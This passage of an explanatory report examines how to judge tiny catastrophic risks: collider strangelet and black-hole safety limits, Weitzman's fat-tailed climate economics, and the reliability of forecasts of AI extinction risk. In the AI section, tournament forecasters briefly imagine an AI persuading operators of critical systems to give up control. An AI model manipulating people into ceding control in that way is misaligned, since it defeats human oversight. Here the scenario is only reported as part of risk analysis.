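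Dar and colleagues therefore considered cosmic rays that collide head-on in space. Slow strangelets from these collisions would drift until they became part of a new star, and would then destroy it in an explosion like a supernova. Astronomers see only a few supernovae per galaxy every thousand years. From this, they derived an upper limit on the risk from RHIC that works out at 1 in 50 million over ten years.

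This argument has a gap too, because a strangelet that lasted a second and then decayed could be dangerous on Earth but would not survive long enough in space to enter a star. Jaffe and colleagues found such possibilities contrived, but they conceded that no limit based purely on observation was fully satisfactory. In *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC*, Kent (2000) concluded more generally that a limit is only as trustworthy as the assumptions behind it. To rely on a limit of 1 in 50 million, a person has to believe that the chance of any assumption being wrong is no more than about 1 in 50 million.

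### How many deaths a tiny risk allows

Kent (2003), in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, calculated that even a risk of 1 in 50 million would mean 120 expected deaths among the six billion people then alive. The most cautious of the limits from the Moon allowed up to 60,000 expected deaths. He first published double that figure and corrected it in 2015. The table applies his calculation to each limit.

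| Evidence | Collisions treated as equivalent to RHIC's | Highest risk over ten years | Expected deaths at that risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moon | Iron on iron, at lower energy | 1 in 50 billion | 0.12 |
| Supernovae | Very heavy nuclei, at RHIC's energy | 1 in 50 million | 120 |
| Moon | Very heavy nuclei on iron, at lower energy | 1 in 500,000 | 12,000 |
| Moon | Iron on iron, at RHIC's energy | 1 in 100,000 | 60,000 |
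| Moon | Very heavy nuclei on iron, at RHIC's energy | No useful limit | Up to 6 billion |

Kent thinks no government would have approved RHIC if it were certain to kill 120 people, so the supernova limit could not by itself show that the experiment was acceptable. He stresses that these figures are upper limits, not estimates; the true risk is zero if current theory is right.

Some physicists misread their own upper limits on the risk. Dar and colleagues wrote that it was "safe to run RHIC for 500 million years", but their limit allows up to about a 63% chance of destroying the Earth in that time. According to Kent, the first version of the Brookhaven review described a limit of about 1 in 10,000 as leaving "a comfortable margin of error". The reviewers removed the remark after he criticized it, and said that they would not try to decide what risk was acceptable.

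Hardly anyone else had tried either. The physicist Arthur Compton reportedly said he would have stopped the first atomic bomb tests if the chance of a global catastrophe had been above three in a million, but his colleague Hans Bethe thought Compton had made that figure up. Kent started from British rules on radioactive waste, which he read as forbidding more than a one-in-a-million chance per year of killing about five people. Scaling this to the whole population gives a maximum yearly risk of about 1 in 10^15 of killing everyone. Every limit in the table is at least 2,000 times higher than that. Kent accepts that his standard ignores the benefits of the research, and that counting them might justify a looser one.

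### Adding the chance of a flaw

Kent's warning about assumptions has a simple mathematical form. In *Probing the Improbable*, Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008) point out that when a safety report calculates a risk of one in a billion, the figure holds only if the report's argument is sound. If *X* is the catastrophe, the full probability is

P(*X*) = P(*X* if sound) × P(sound) + P(*X* if flawed) × P(flawed).

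Suppose that the argument has a one in 1,000 chance of being flawed, and that the risk of catastrophe would be one in 10,000 if it were. Then

P(*X*) = (10^−9 × 0.999) + (10^−4 × 10^−3) ≈ 10^−9 + 10^−7.

The total risk is about one in ten million, a hundred times the calculated figure, and 99% of it comes from the possibility that the safety argument is flawed. Ord and colleagues use one in 1,000 for both the chance of a flaw and the chance of a catastrophe if there is one, which gives one in a million.

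The formula is another case of averaging over an uncertain probability. Reviewers of the *Reactor Safety Study* had a similar worry when they said that the study understated its own error. The correction would make almost no difference to a calculated risk of 10%, but it matters far more when the calculated risk is tiny. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that the CERN physicist Michelangelo Mangano spoke of probabilities below 10^−40 for a black-hole disaster at the LHC, but no human reasoning is reliable enough to support a figure that small.

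The correction could change a decision. Suppose that delaying a collider for a year of further study would cost $100 million and have a 90% chance of exposing any real danger in time. At $10 million per life, the loss of six billion people would be valued at $60,000 trillion. The delay is worth its cost if the probability of catastrophe exceeds $100 million divided by 90% of $60,000 trillion, or about 1 in 540 million. The laboratory should therefore start at once if the risk is one in a billion, as calculated, but wait if it is one in ten million, as corrected.

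### How often arguments are flawed

Ord and colleagues estimated the rate of flaws from several kinds of evidence. Journals had retracted about 6 in 100,000 papers in a large biomedical database, but according to a statistical model, the rate would be between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. Hospital staff give the wrong dose of a drug about 1–2% of the time, even though lives depend on it. Risk analysts are probably more careful, but the supernova argument has about thirty steps. If each step has even a 1 in 10,000 chance of a mistake, the whole argument has a 0.3% chance of containing one.

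An argument can also fail because its model leaves something out. In 1954 American physicists expected a hydrogen bomb test, Castle Bravo, to yield 4 to 8 megatons. It yielded 15 because they had neglected the contribution of one form of lithium. The fallout killed a Japanese fisherman.

Biomedical retractions are only loosely relevant to physics, as Ord and colleagues acknowledge. The debate about colliders is a closer comparison, and its record of errors is worse. In *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?* (2005), published when RHIC had been running for five years, Tegmark and Bostrom pointed out that the Earth's survival is poor evidence of safety, since we could not have observed anything else. They proposed a new limit on the risk of 1 in 10^12 a year, based partly on how late in the universe's history the Earth had formed. Kent replied in *Comments on an argument of Tegmark and Bostrom*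 that this contained "a fundamental error", since most of the catastrophes they considered would destroy existing planets without stopping new ones from forming. His objection is weaker for vacuum decay, which might do both. Since a paper correcting earlier safety arguments needed correction itself, a flaw rate of one in 1,000 looks optimistic for this literature.

### The risk if the argument fails

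None of those mistakes hid a real danger. A flawed argument can still have a true conclusion, so the formula must also include the risk of catastrophe if the argument is flawed. There is very little evidence about that risk. The table holds the calculated risk fixed at one in a billion and the chance of a flaw at one in 1,000.

| Risk if the argument is flawed | Total risk | Worth delaying for a year? |
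|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 1 in 100,000 | Yes |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10 million | Yes |
| 1 in a million | 1 in 500 million | Barely |
| 1 in a billion | 1 in a billion | No |

Ord and colleagues argued that the LHC's safety case did not rule out disaster with enough confidence. They supposed that people would accept at most 1,000 expected deaths and that the safety case had only a one in 10,000 chance of being flawed. The chance of disaster if the case was flawed would then have to be below 0.15%, and they thought it "overly bold" to assume this without a substantial argument.

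That seems too pessimistic. Someone who learns that a safety argument is flawed goes back to what they would have believed without it, and they may have other good reasons to expect no disaster. Jaffe and colleagues point out that an assumption that defeats the evidence from the Moon or from supernovae doesn't make strangelets easier to produce. Still, a risk of 0.15% is more than a million times higher than one in a billion, and it is hard to show that the right figure is below one in a million, which is roughly what the case against delay requires. The formula gives a good reason to distrust the calculated risk, but it doesn't provide an accurate replacement.

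The formula also applies to Ord and colleagues' own argument, which could be wrong. They reply that this changes little. Even if there is only a 10% chance that their method is right, the total in the example is still about 1 in 90 million, and the delay is still worthwhile.

### Arguments that fail separately

A second safety argument helps if it doesn't share the weaknesses of the first. If each has a one in 1,000 chance of being flawed, and the flaws are independent, the chance that both are flawed is one in a million. With the other figures unchanged, the total risk falls almost to one in a billion, and the delay is no longer worthwhile. But if one flaw in ten affects both arguments, as one closed valve can disable both of a reactor's pumps, the total risk is about one in 90 million and the laboratory should wait.

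The best example of separate safety arguments concerns black holes at the LHC. Physicists had mostly assumed that any such black hole would evaporate at once through Hawking radiation, which nobody has observed directly. *Astrophysical implications of hypothetical stable TeV-scale black holes* (Giddings and Mangano, 2008) examines what would happen if it did not. Most black holes made by cosmic rays would start with an electric charge, which would slow them until they stopped inside the Earth or the Sun. Both still exist, so charged black holes must be harmless. A dangerous black hole would have to lose its charge without evaporating, but both processes depend on similar quantum effects. If the theory of evaporation is wrong, black holes may also keep their charge, which would strengthen this second argument.

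They then assumed that black holes could be both stable and neutral. The LHC could make black holes only if space has extra dimensions that strengthen gravity at short distances. If gravity returns to normal at a distance of 20 nanometres or less, a black hole would grow too slowly to harm the Earth during the Sun's lifetime. If that distance is more than about 1.5 nanometres, black holes made by cosmic rays would have destroyed white dwarfs (the dense remnants of stars) that have survived for more than a billion years. The two ranges overlap by a factor of about thirteen, so a moderate error in either calculation would not leave a gap between them.

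Giddings and Mangano gave no probability of disaster, but with their three lines of defence, the unknown chance of disaster if the safety argument is flawed matters much less. If each line has a one in 1,000 chance of failing, and they fail independently, the chance that all three fail is one in a billion. That is below the break-even probability for the delay, even if disaster would then be certain. Ord and colleagues praised this layered approach, but did not think the LHC's safety report should be the final word.

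The arguments about strangelets overlap more. Kent notes that the limits from the Moon and supernovae rest on theoretical assumptions, so an error in the theory could undermine both kinds of reassurance at once. Some of those assumptions became easier to defend after RHIC started. *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions* (Ellis, Giudice and colleagues, 2008) reports that RHIC's collisions between copper nuclei, which are close in size to iron, fitted the same "furnace" model as its collisions between gold nuclei. The particles produced also had at least as wide a spread of speeds as the Moon argument had assumed.

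### Why the colliders ran

The limits did not settle whether to run RHIC. They ranged from 1 in 50 billion to no useful limit, and the break-even probability for a year's delay fell within that range. Jaffe and colleagues wrote that they ultimately relied on theory. But Kent understands that the US government approved the experiments partly based on the first version of their paper, which contained mistaken remarks about risk, and he knew of no attempt to seek approval again after they revised it. He thought that more research and a cautious start could have lowered the limits considerably. The theoretical case gave strong reason to think a strangelet disaster was very unlikely, but neither it nor the limits showed that a year's delay would have been a waste of money.

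The supernova limit was even weaker for the LHC. Dar and colleagues calculated that its safety margin was about 50,000 times smaller for the LHC's collisions between lead nuclei than for RHIC, which implies a ceiling on the risk of about 1 in 1,000 over ten years. They recommended finding better arguments. Ellis and colleagues later used RHIC's results to argue that the LHC was even less likely than RHIC to make strangelets, because its collisions would be at least as hot and the matter in them more thinly spread. This argument was stronger than the original case for RHIC's safety, but it still depended on one model of how particles form.

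For black holes, independent arguments came close to settling the decision for anyone who counts only the people now alive. Kent estimates that counting future generations could make the loss ten million times larger, which would lower the break-even probability by the same factor. A more powerful machine would also need a new analysis, because cosmic rays energetic enough to match its collisions are rarer. Sokolov and Pshirkov (2016) began such an analysis in *Possibility of hypothetical stable micro black hole production*, for a proposed collider with about seven times the LHC's energy, again using white dwarfs and neutron stars as evidence.

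## Climate catastrophe: when the expected loss has no finite value

The break-even rule assumes that the expected loss is a finite number. It was finite for the colliders, because the loss would have been everyone on Earth and only its probability was in doubt. Climate change could cause losses of many sizes, and nobody knows how large the worst would be. In *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, the economist Martin Weitzman (2009) proved that under certain assumptions the expected loss is then infinite, a result he called the "dismal theorem". If two policies both have infinite expected losses, comparing their expected values cannot show which is better.

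### Learning the spread from little data

Weitzman's main example is climate sensitivity, the warming that a doubling of carbon dioxide eventually causes. In 2007 the UN's climate panel, the IPCC, gave a best estimate of 3°C and a likely range of 2 to 4.5°C, and said it could not exclude much higher values. From the 22 studies that the panel cited, Weitzman inferred roughly a 5% chance of more than 7°C and a 1% chance of more than 10°C. He then allowed for gases that warming might release from permafrost and the sea floor, which raised his estimates to a 5% chance of more than 10°C and a 1% chance of more than 20°C. He called these "unbelievably crude ballpark estimates".

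He thinks such estimates have to be crude. Scientists can learn about the middle of a distribution from data, but extreme cases are rare, so there is little evidence about how fast the probabilities fall further out. A distribution has a thin tail if the probabilities fall exponentially or faster, as in the bell-shaped normal distribution, and a fat tail if they fall more slowly.

A normal distribution has a thin tail, but a forecaster who has to estimate its spread from a few observations faces a fat one. The forecaster must average over all the spreads that might be right, and the widest ones supply most of the extreme outcomes. The result is a Student-t distribution, which looks much like the normal in the middle. Weitzman proves that an unknown spread has a similar effect on a wide class of distributions.

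The theorem also depends on an assumption about harm. Economists usually assume that losing a dollar hurts more when people are poorer. One common formula for the loss is 1/*C* − 1, where *C* is consumption as a share of today's. Halving consumption then gives a loss of 1, cutting it by 90% gives 9, and cutting it by 99% gives 99. The loss grows without limit as consumption approaches zero.

In a simple model, each step towards a worse climate halves consumption and each step towards a better one doubles it. The loss from an outcome *z* steps worse than the median is 2^*z* − 1. The table compares a normal distribution for *z* with the t distribution that someone would use after only four observations.

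| Steps worse than the median | Loss | Chance of something worse: normal | Chance of something worse: t |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 1 in 3.5 million | 1 in 130 |
| 10 | 1,023 | 1 in 1.3 × 10^23 | 1 in 940 |
| 20 | About 1 million | 1 in 4 × 10^88 | 1 in 7,300 |

Going from ten steps to twenty multiplies the loss by about a thousand. The probability falls by a factor of more than 10^65 under the normal distribution, so extreme outcomes add almost nothing to the expected loss, which is 0.27. Under the t distribution, it falls only by a factor of about eight, so outcomes near twenty steps add far more to the total than outcomes near ten, and outcomes near forty add more still. The total grows without limit, so the expected loss has no finite value.

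If an analyst ignores outcomes that seem too unlikely to matter, the expected loss depends heavily on the cut-off. It is 1.6 if the analyst leaves out the worst thousandth of the t distribution, but about 130 if only the worst ten-thousandth is left out. Four observations cannot show which cut-off is right.

A better central estimate doesn't help either. If research showed that every outcome would be one step milder than expected, 1/*C* would halve in every case, but half of an infinite sum is still infinite. In the earlier cases, even a wide range of probabilities gave a range of expected losses that a government could compare with a price, but here the range has no upper end because nobody knows the shape of the tail.

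### Which assumptions the theorem needs

William Nordhaus, who pioneered the economics of climate change, thinks the theorem applies only in special circumstances. In *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events* (2010), he first objects to the assumption that harm grows without limit. That assumption implies that a society should spend $10 trillion to deflect an asteroid even if the chance of an impact is one in 10^20. In practice, societies accept tiny risks of ruin when preventing them would be extremely expensive.

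He also points out that a fat tail isn't enough to make the expected loss infinite. Suppose the chance of 1/*C* exceeding some large number *x* falls in proportion to 1/*x*^*k*. This is a fat tail, but with the loss formula above, the expected loss is finite whenever *k* is greater than 1. Nordhaus estimated *k* from past economic disasters, mostly in 188 countries since 1950, and got figures between about 2.3 and 4.5. These figures are useful evidence about how far economies fall in wars and revolutions, but weaker evidence about extreme warming, which none of those countries had experienced and which would affect all their trading partners at once.

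Third, he argues that climate sensitivity probably has an upper limit. Using 400,000 years of temperatures and carbon dioxide levels from Antarctic ice, he calculated that it is unlikely to exceed about 12°C. If warming has a limit, the expected loss is finite as long as the harm at that limit is finite.

But nobody knows how bad 12°C of warming would be. In *Fat-Tailed Uncertainty in the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2011), Weitzman notes that the formula in Nordhaus's climate model puts the damage from 10°C of warming at only 19% of world output, though Nordhaus never meant it for such high temperatures. According to a heat-stress study Weitzman cites, 11 to 12°C of warming would leave more than half of today's population living in places where, at least once a year, about six hours of exposure could kill. Assuming an upper limit on warming therefore makes the expected loss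 finite, but the harm remains very uncertain.

Pindyck (2010), in *Fat Tails, Thin Tails, and Climate Change Policy*, accepts that the temperature distribution may have a fat tail but assumes a limit on the harm. Like Weitzman, he measures harm by the value of an extra unit of consumption, which rises as people become poorer. He compares a thin-tailed and a fat-tailed distribution that each give about a 10% chance of more than 4.5°C of warming by the end of the century. With no limit on harm, an extra unit is worth on average 13 times as much as today under the thin-tailed distribution and infinitely more under the fat-tailed one.

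If the value stops rising at 6°C, however, Pindyck's formulas give an average of about 11 under the thin tail and 9 under the fat tail. If it stops rising at 20°C, the averages are 13 under the thin tail and 21 under the fat tail. A thin tail can justify more spending on emissions cuts than a fat one because it may put more probability on moderately severe warming. Pindyck concludes that the debate over fat and thin tails is misplaced, and that the whole distribution matters, along with the harm at each temperature.

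The tail matters even if one rejects the theorem. In *Why extremely unlikely climate events matter*, Quiggin (2018) attributes about half or more of the expected harm from climate change to outcomes with a probability of 5% or less, which the IPCC would call "extremely unlikely".

### Putting a value on survival

Weitzman does not think anyone should pay an infinite amount to prevent climate change. In his 2011 article he calls infinity "a side show". He is more concerned that economists can replace it with almost any finite number by choosing where to cap the possible harm.

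Weitzman's own limit is the value of survival, which is the largest loss that counts in the simple model. Economists estimate the value of a person's life from what people pay for small reductions in their risk of death, and Weitzman takes it to be about 100 times a year's consumption. He thinks the survival of civilisation might be worth far more than that per person, but nobody knows how much.

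| Largest loss that counts, in years of consumption | Expected loss: normal | Expected loss: t |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.27 | 1.2 |
| 10,000 | 0.27 | 8 |
| 1 million | 0.27 | 180 |
| 1 billion | 0.27 | 49,000 |
| No limit | 0.27 | No finite value |

The cap makes no noticeable difference to the expected loss under the normal distribution but largely determines it under the t distribution. Believing that the fat tail is probably wrong doesn't help much. With a cap of 1 million, someone who gives the t distribution only a 1% chance of being right should still expect a loss of about 2.1, eight times the figure for the normal distribution.

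In Weitzman's example, a catastrophe has a known 0.5% chance of ending all life. If survival is worth 1,000 years of consumption, people should be willing to give up 83% of their consumption to avoid the catastrophe. His formula gives 33% if survival is worth 100 years and 98% if it is worth 10,000. By contrast, *Uncertain Outcomes and Climate Change Policy* (Pindyck, 2012) fitted thin-tailed distributions to published climate studies and generally found that people should give up less than 2% of their consumption to limit warming.

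More data about the spread can make the cap much less important. With eleven observations instead of four, the expected loss in the model is about 0.4 under every cap in the table, though it is still infinite without a cap. The theorem therefore matters in practice when evidence about the spread is scarce compared with the value of survival. Weitzman thinks this is true of climate change but not of asteroids, because astronomers know a good deal about asteroids' orbits and how often they have hit the Earth.

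### Ranking policies with infinite expected losses

Subtracting one infinite expected loss from another gives no answer, but analysts can still rank some policies. Nordhaus points out that the theorem contains no policies. To compare two policies, an analyst can calculate the difference in their losses in each possible outcome and then average the differences. That average may be finite even when both expected losses are infinite. For example, a sea wall might protect a city from moderate warming but be useless in the worst cases. Losses in those cases are the same with or without the wall, so they cancel out. This method works only if the policy makes little or no difference to the worst outcomes.

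Cutting emissions changes the chance of the worst outcomes. Weitzman estimated the probability of extreme warming at different concentrations of greenhouse gases, measured in parts per million (ppm) of carbon dioxide or its equivalent. The level before the industrial revolution was 280 ppm.

| Eventual warming | Fat tail: 700 ppm, 500 ppm | Thin tail: 700 ppm, 500 ppm |
|---|---|---|
| At least 5°C | 25%, 6.5% | 29%, 2% |
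| At least 10°C | 3.2%, 0.8% | 0.1%, 1 in 10 billion |

Under both shapes, extreme warming is much less likely at 500 ppm. If two policies differ only in that one makes every large loss less likely, that policy is better whatever cap an analyst puts on the loss. The analyst can then rank the two without knowing the shape of the tail or the value of survival.

The cap matters again if the safer policy costs more. Suppose a policy reduces the expected loss in the simple model by a tenth but costs people 20% of their consumption today, a loss of 0.25 on the same scale. The policy isn't worth its cost with a cap of 100, when it saves only 0.12, but it is with a cap of 10,000, when it saves 0.8. With no cap, even a slight reduction in the chance of every extreme loss would justify almost any cost.

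Some policies reduce one extreme risk but create another. Weitzman mentions that buried carbon dioxide might escape, and that reflecting sunlight away from the Earth could have disastrous side effects. An analyst could compare such policies under higher and higher caps on the loss, and accept the ranking if it stops changing. But the choice would then depend on the very worst outcomes, for which the evidence is weakest.

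Analysts can instead cut off the tail of the distribution, which means treating some outcomes as impossible. Nordhaus argues that physics might justify this for temperature. Weitzman objects that, without such a reason, analysts are setting a probability to exactly zero because they don't know what it is.

Governments also have to pay for protection against other catastrophes. Pindyck points out that if there were twelve, and each considered alone justified spending 10% of national income, the total would be 120%. A government would have to spend less on each, even if every loss were capped at a finite value.

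Waiting for more evidence would be a good strategy if people could reverse the damage quickly. In *Reactions to the Nordhaus Critique* (2009), Weitzman says that Nordhaus relies on people reversing it in this way, but Weitzman doubts that they would do so in time. According to estimates in Weitzman's 2011 article, if carbon dioxide peaked at 800 ppm and all emissions then stopped, the level would still be about 650 ppm a century later and 500 ppm after a thousand years.

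### Narrower estimates of climate sensitivity

Scientists have narrowed the range for climate sensitivity since Weitzman wrote. In 2020 an assessment led by Steven Sherwood put the likely range at roughly 2.6 to 4°C. Imdieke's *Climate Sensitivity to CO2 Emissions* describes this as the first change to the consensus estimate in 40 years. The IPCC's 2021 report kept the best estimate of 3°C. It gave a likely range of 2.5 to 4°C and a very likely range of 2 to 5°C, as the Substack writer justdean explains in *Climate Sensitivity*.

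Researchers still disagree about the centre of the range. *The DOE Challenge to Sherwood's ECS Estimate* (2025) describes how a US Department of Energy report used a 2022 reanalysis by Nicholas Lewis to challenge Sherwood's result. Lewis's median was 2.2°C, with a 5% chance of more than 3.2°C. In 2023, Hansen and colleagues used evidence from the end of the last ice age to estimate 4.8°C, give or take 1.2°C. Carbon Pulse's *Earth's GHG sensitivity likely higher than thought, worsening climate risks, warns report* (January 2026) covered another report that favoured a higher figure.

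The effect of the narrower range on the tail depends on the tail's shape. In 2011 Weitzman fitted a fat-tailed and a thin-tailed distribution to a median of 3°C and a 15% chance of more than 4.5°C. The second row of the table shows the same calculation with a 5% chance of more than 5°C, which is a natural reading of the IPCC's newer range.

| Evidence | Above 6°C: fat tail, thin tail | Above 10°C: fat tail, thin tail |
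|---|---|---|
| 15% chance of more than 4.5°C | 6%, 2% | 1.4%, 1 in 1.4 million |
| 5% chance of more than 5°C | 2%, 0.7% | 0.2%, 1 in 230 million |

With a fat tail, the newer evidence makes a sensitivity above 10°C about one-sixth as likely, which lowers the expected loss if the loss is capped. But the probabilities given by the two tail shapes now differ by a factor of about 500,000, up from 20,000.

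How fast harm grows with temperature determines whether the expected loss is still infinite. In Pindyck's model, the value of an extra unit of consumption rises roughly with the square or cube of the temperature. The fat tail in the second row falls faster, roughly as one over the temperature to the power 4.5, so the expected value would be finite even without a cap. If harm grows exponentially with temperature, as Weitzman assumes, the expected value is infinite in both rows. The power of 4.5 is also an assumption, because it comes from the type of curve fitted to the data and nobody has observed the tail.

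Forecasts of emissions have improved too. Climate modellers have lowered the warming in their highest scenario for 2100 from 4.6°C to 3.3°C, according to bne IntelliNews' *Climate modellers cut the worst case for the first time in four generations* (2026). They did so because the old scenarios assumed that coal use would grow and renewable energy would stay expensive, and neither happened. Lower emissions make extreme warming less likely whether the tail is fat or thin, but the new scenarios don't show which it is.

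## AI catastrophe: can the forecasts be shown to be accurate enough?

People disagree about the whole probability distribution for AI catastrophe, whereas climate scientists disagree about the tail of a distribution whose middle they know fairly well. Forecasts of the chance that AI will cause human extinction this century run from almost zero to more than 10%. A government can use these forecasts to compare options only if there is some reason to think they are accurate, because otherwise they don't narrow the set of probabilities it has to consider.

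The computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, argue that the forecasts are unreliable because nobody can show that 1% is closer to the truth than 0.01%. They conclude that governments should not restrict AI development on the basis of such numbers. They do not object to giving probabilities to events that have never happened, and more decimal places would not satisfy them. Their objection is to the forecasts' accuracy, so if it is right, it could undermine a comparison of options that relies on them.

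### No past cases and no tested theory

A forecaster can sometimes convince a sceptic by counting similar cases, as car insurers do. Narayanan and Kapoor suppose that an insurer's estimates might vary by 20% depending on which past drivers it counts, which is good enough for selling insurance. For extinction caused by AI, people have tried counting animal extinctions, industrial revolutions and accidents that killed many people. None of these shows whether anyone will build superintelligent AI (AI far more capable than people) or whether people would lose control of it.

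A tested theory can make up for a lack of past cases. Nobody has seen an asteroid cause a global catastrophe, but astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate to large ones because they know roughly how the frequency falls as the energy rises. Data from nuclear tests, with a few assumptions from physics, then indicate how large an impact would darken the sky for long enough to ruin agriculture. Nothing similar exists for AI. Some researchers predict when AI will match people by assuming that it needs about as much computation as a human brain, but Narayanan and Kapoor consider this much shakier than the asteroid model. It also doesn't address whether people could control such an AI.

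Plentiful data would not necessarily help. The blogger titotal, in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, describes a study of more than 13,000 terrorist attacks, in which the number of deaths follows a regular curve. Extending the curve to the whole human population gives a 3-in-a-billion chance of extinction from terrorism over fifty years. But the data cover only three factors of ten and the extrapolation covers another seven, so a slight bend in the curve could lower the estimate a thousandfold. Even the asteroid model cannot show whether people would manage to deflect a large asteroid.

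### What the 2022 tournament found

Without past cases or a theory, forecasters rely on judgment. Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* describes the most careful attempt to collect such judgments, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of June to October 2022. Some of its 169 participants were experts on particular threats, and others were superforecasters like those in the 2024 nuclear survey. They made forecasts, exchanged arguments for months and had incentives to persuade one another. The table shows the probabilities they gave for AI causing extinction by 2100, as Narayanan and Kapoor report them.

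| Group | Lower quartile | Median | Upper quartile |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI experts | 0.25% | 3% | 12% |
| Superforecasters | Close to zero | 0.38% | 1% |

The experts' upper quartile is at least a hundred times the superforecasters' lower quartile. The Lugar survey on nuclear attack also found a wide spread, but its respondents had not spent months discussing the question. Narayanan and Kapoor also looked at the participants' written reasons and found almost no quantitative models. Some forecasters imagined an AI that persuades the operators of critical systems to give up control, and others imagined one that looks for resources in space and leaves the Earth alone.

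Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), who organised the tournament, report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that neither side changed the other's views much. The people most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the long range but not the short range, and they overestimated how worried everyone else was. Karger and colleagues think this fits people who look for confirmation more freely when they won't soon be proved wrong. But people who expect danger only from much more advanced AI should also give low figures for the next few years and high ones for later, so the overestimate of other people's forecasts is better evidence of bias.

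The way a question is asked can affect the answer more than who answers it. When the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed American college graduates, their median probability of extinction from AI by 2100 was 2%. The institute then gave people from the same sample examples of rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and asked them to fill in the blank in "1 in X". The median answer was 1 in 30 million, lower by a factor of 600,000. titotal attributes the gap to anchoring, the tendency to stay near numbers one has just seen, and points out that at least one of the two answers must be wrong by many orders of magnitude. People who work with probabilities may be harder to sway than these members of the public.

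### Errors in both directions

Narayanan and Kapoor suspect the forecasts are too high. People who believe AI can transform the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who worry about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting. In some circles, a high estimate has become a sign of commitment. The scoring rules also encourage higher estimates, because a forecaster who gives 0% to something that then happens can receive an unlimited penalty, while one who gives 1% to something that never happens loses almost nothing.

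Narayanan and Kapoor note that the usual scoring rules reward an unsure forecaster for reporting the mean of the probabilities that might be right, which can be far above the median. This is less of a problem than it seems, because the mean is also the right figure for calculating expected value in a single decision, as Howard showed. A forecaster torn equally between 0.01% and 10% should report about 5%, and a government that trusts this forecaster should use that figure.

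They leave aside reasons why forecasts might be too low, because they think the burden of proof falls on those who want to restrict people's freedom. Someone can accept this view of what governments owe their citizens without believing that the forecasts are too high. titotal lists errors in both directions. A person who knows nothing about supervolcanoes may, out of modesty, give a 5% chance of a giant eruption at Yellowstone within fifty years, when geologists' figures imply about 1 in 14,000. In 2015, the election forecaster Nate Silver gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican nomination by imagining six hurdles and a 50% chance of clearing each. That estimate was much too low because the hurdles, like the pumps in a reactor, were not independent. Many calculations of AI risk also multiply the probabilities of a chain of steps.

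Molly Hickman, who helped to run the tournament, has replied to Narayanan and Kapoor that forecasts are useful even when people disagree about them, partly because changes in a forecast carry information. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the probability that Russia would invade Ukraine before 2023 was 34% in mid-December 2021, 45% in late January and 70% about two weeks before the invasion, while newspapers were printing confident articles on both sides. This example supports the use of forecasts for wars. Narayanan and Kapoor can accept that, because there have been many wars and forecasters have a record on similar questions.

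Hickman also argues that numbers let people connect distant risks to nearer events. In her example, a sceptic puts the risk from AI at one in a million and gives a 1% chance to a cyberattack in which AI helps to shut down the US power grid for a day. If the attack happened, the sceptic would raise the estimate of AI risk to one in a thousand. These figures are inconsistent, because a 1% chance of arriving at one in a thousand already contributes one in 100,000, which is ten times the sceptic's starting figure. Nobody would have found the mistake if the sceptic had only said "very unlikely". But finding it doesn't show which numbers should change, and consistent estimates can still be wrong.

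### How many forecasts would expose an exaggerated risk?

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that, in practice, forecasters' scores cannot show which of them exaggerate small risks, and so whom to believe. They imagine two forecasters who both know the true probability of every event, with these probabilities spread evenly between 0 and 100%. One always reports the true probability. The other does too, except that they never report less than 1%. How many forecasts would it take for the first forecaster to have a 95% chance of the better score?

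Narayanan and Kapoor find that detecting systematic exaggeration of small risks takes about a hundred million forecasts under the logarithmic score (the natural logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to whatever happened) and about a trillion under the Brier score, which measures the squared error. They conclude that such exaggeration is "simply empirically undetectable".

Those figures assume that the two forecasters answer different questions. Most of the difference between their scores is then luck, because one may have had easier questions or fewer surprises. If they answer the same questions, their scores are identical whenever the true probability is above 1%, so luck on those questions cancels out. The calculation that follows is original to this report and not taken from the essay.

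Let *e* be the floor, here 0.01, and let *p* be the true probability of an event, with *p* below *e*. If the event doesn't happen, the perfect forecaster gains ln((1 − *p*)/(1 − *e*)) over the other, which is about *e* − *p*. If it does happen, the perfect forecaster loses ln(*e*/*p*). The average gain on the question is therefore about

(*e* − *p*) − *p* ln(*e*/*p*).

When *p* is spread evenly between 0 and *e*, the first term averages *e*/2 and the second *e*/4, so the perfect forecaster gains *e*/4 per question. The variance per question is close to the average of *p* ln²(*e*/*p*), which is also *e*/4. After *n* such questions, the expected lead is *ne*/4 and its standard deviation is the square root of *ne*/4. A normally distributed lead has a 95% chance of being positive when its mean is 1.645 standard deviations above zero, so

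√(*ne*/4) = 1.645, which gives *n* ≈ 10.8/*e*.

With a floor of 1%, that is about 1,080 questions. If the true probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 100%, only a fraction *e* of the questions fall below the floor, so the total needed is 10.8/*e*², or about 108,000. The same steps for the Brier score give 8.1/*e* and 8.1/*e*².

| What the two forecasters answer | Logarithmic score | Brier score |
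|---|---|---|
| Different questions (Narayanan and Kapoor) | About 100 million | About a trillion |
| The same questions, with true probabilities from 0 to 100% | 108,000 | 81,000 |
| The same questions, with all true probabilities below 1% | 1,080 | 810 |

The normal approximation is rough here because only about five of 1,080 events with an average probability of 0.5% will happen, and a total that depends on so few events doesn't follow a bell curve. With a correction for this, the perfect forecaster has about a 93% chance of being ahead under the logarithmic score after 1,080 questions. Reaching 95% takes about 1,400 questions, which is still feasible for a large tournament.

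Larger exaggerations are easier to detect. Suppose one forecaster gives a 1% chance to each event in a series, and another gives one in a million. If 1% is right, there is a 95% chance that at least one of about 300 such events will happen. If none does, the 1% forecasts look too high. Narayanan and Kapoor use these same two figures to illustrate their point about AI, so their example is among the easier cases to test.

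The calculation makes some generous assumptions. It compares a flawed forecaster with a perfect one, whereas two real rivals would both make mistakes. It also treats the events as independent, but a single pandemic or war could decide dozens of questions at once. Finally, someone would have to find a thousand questions about rare events that will have answers within a few years.

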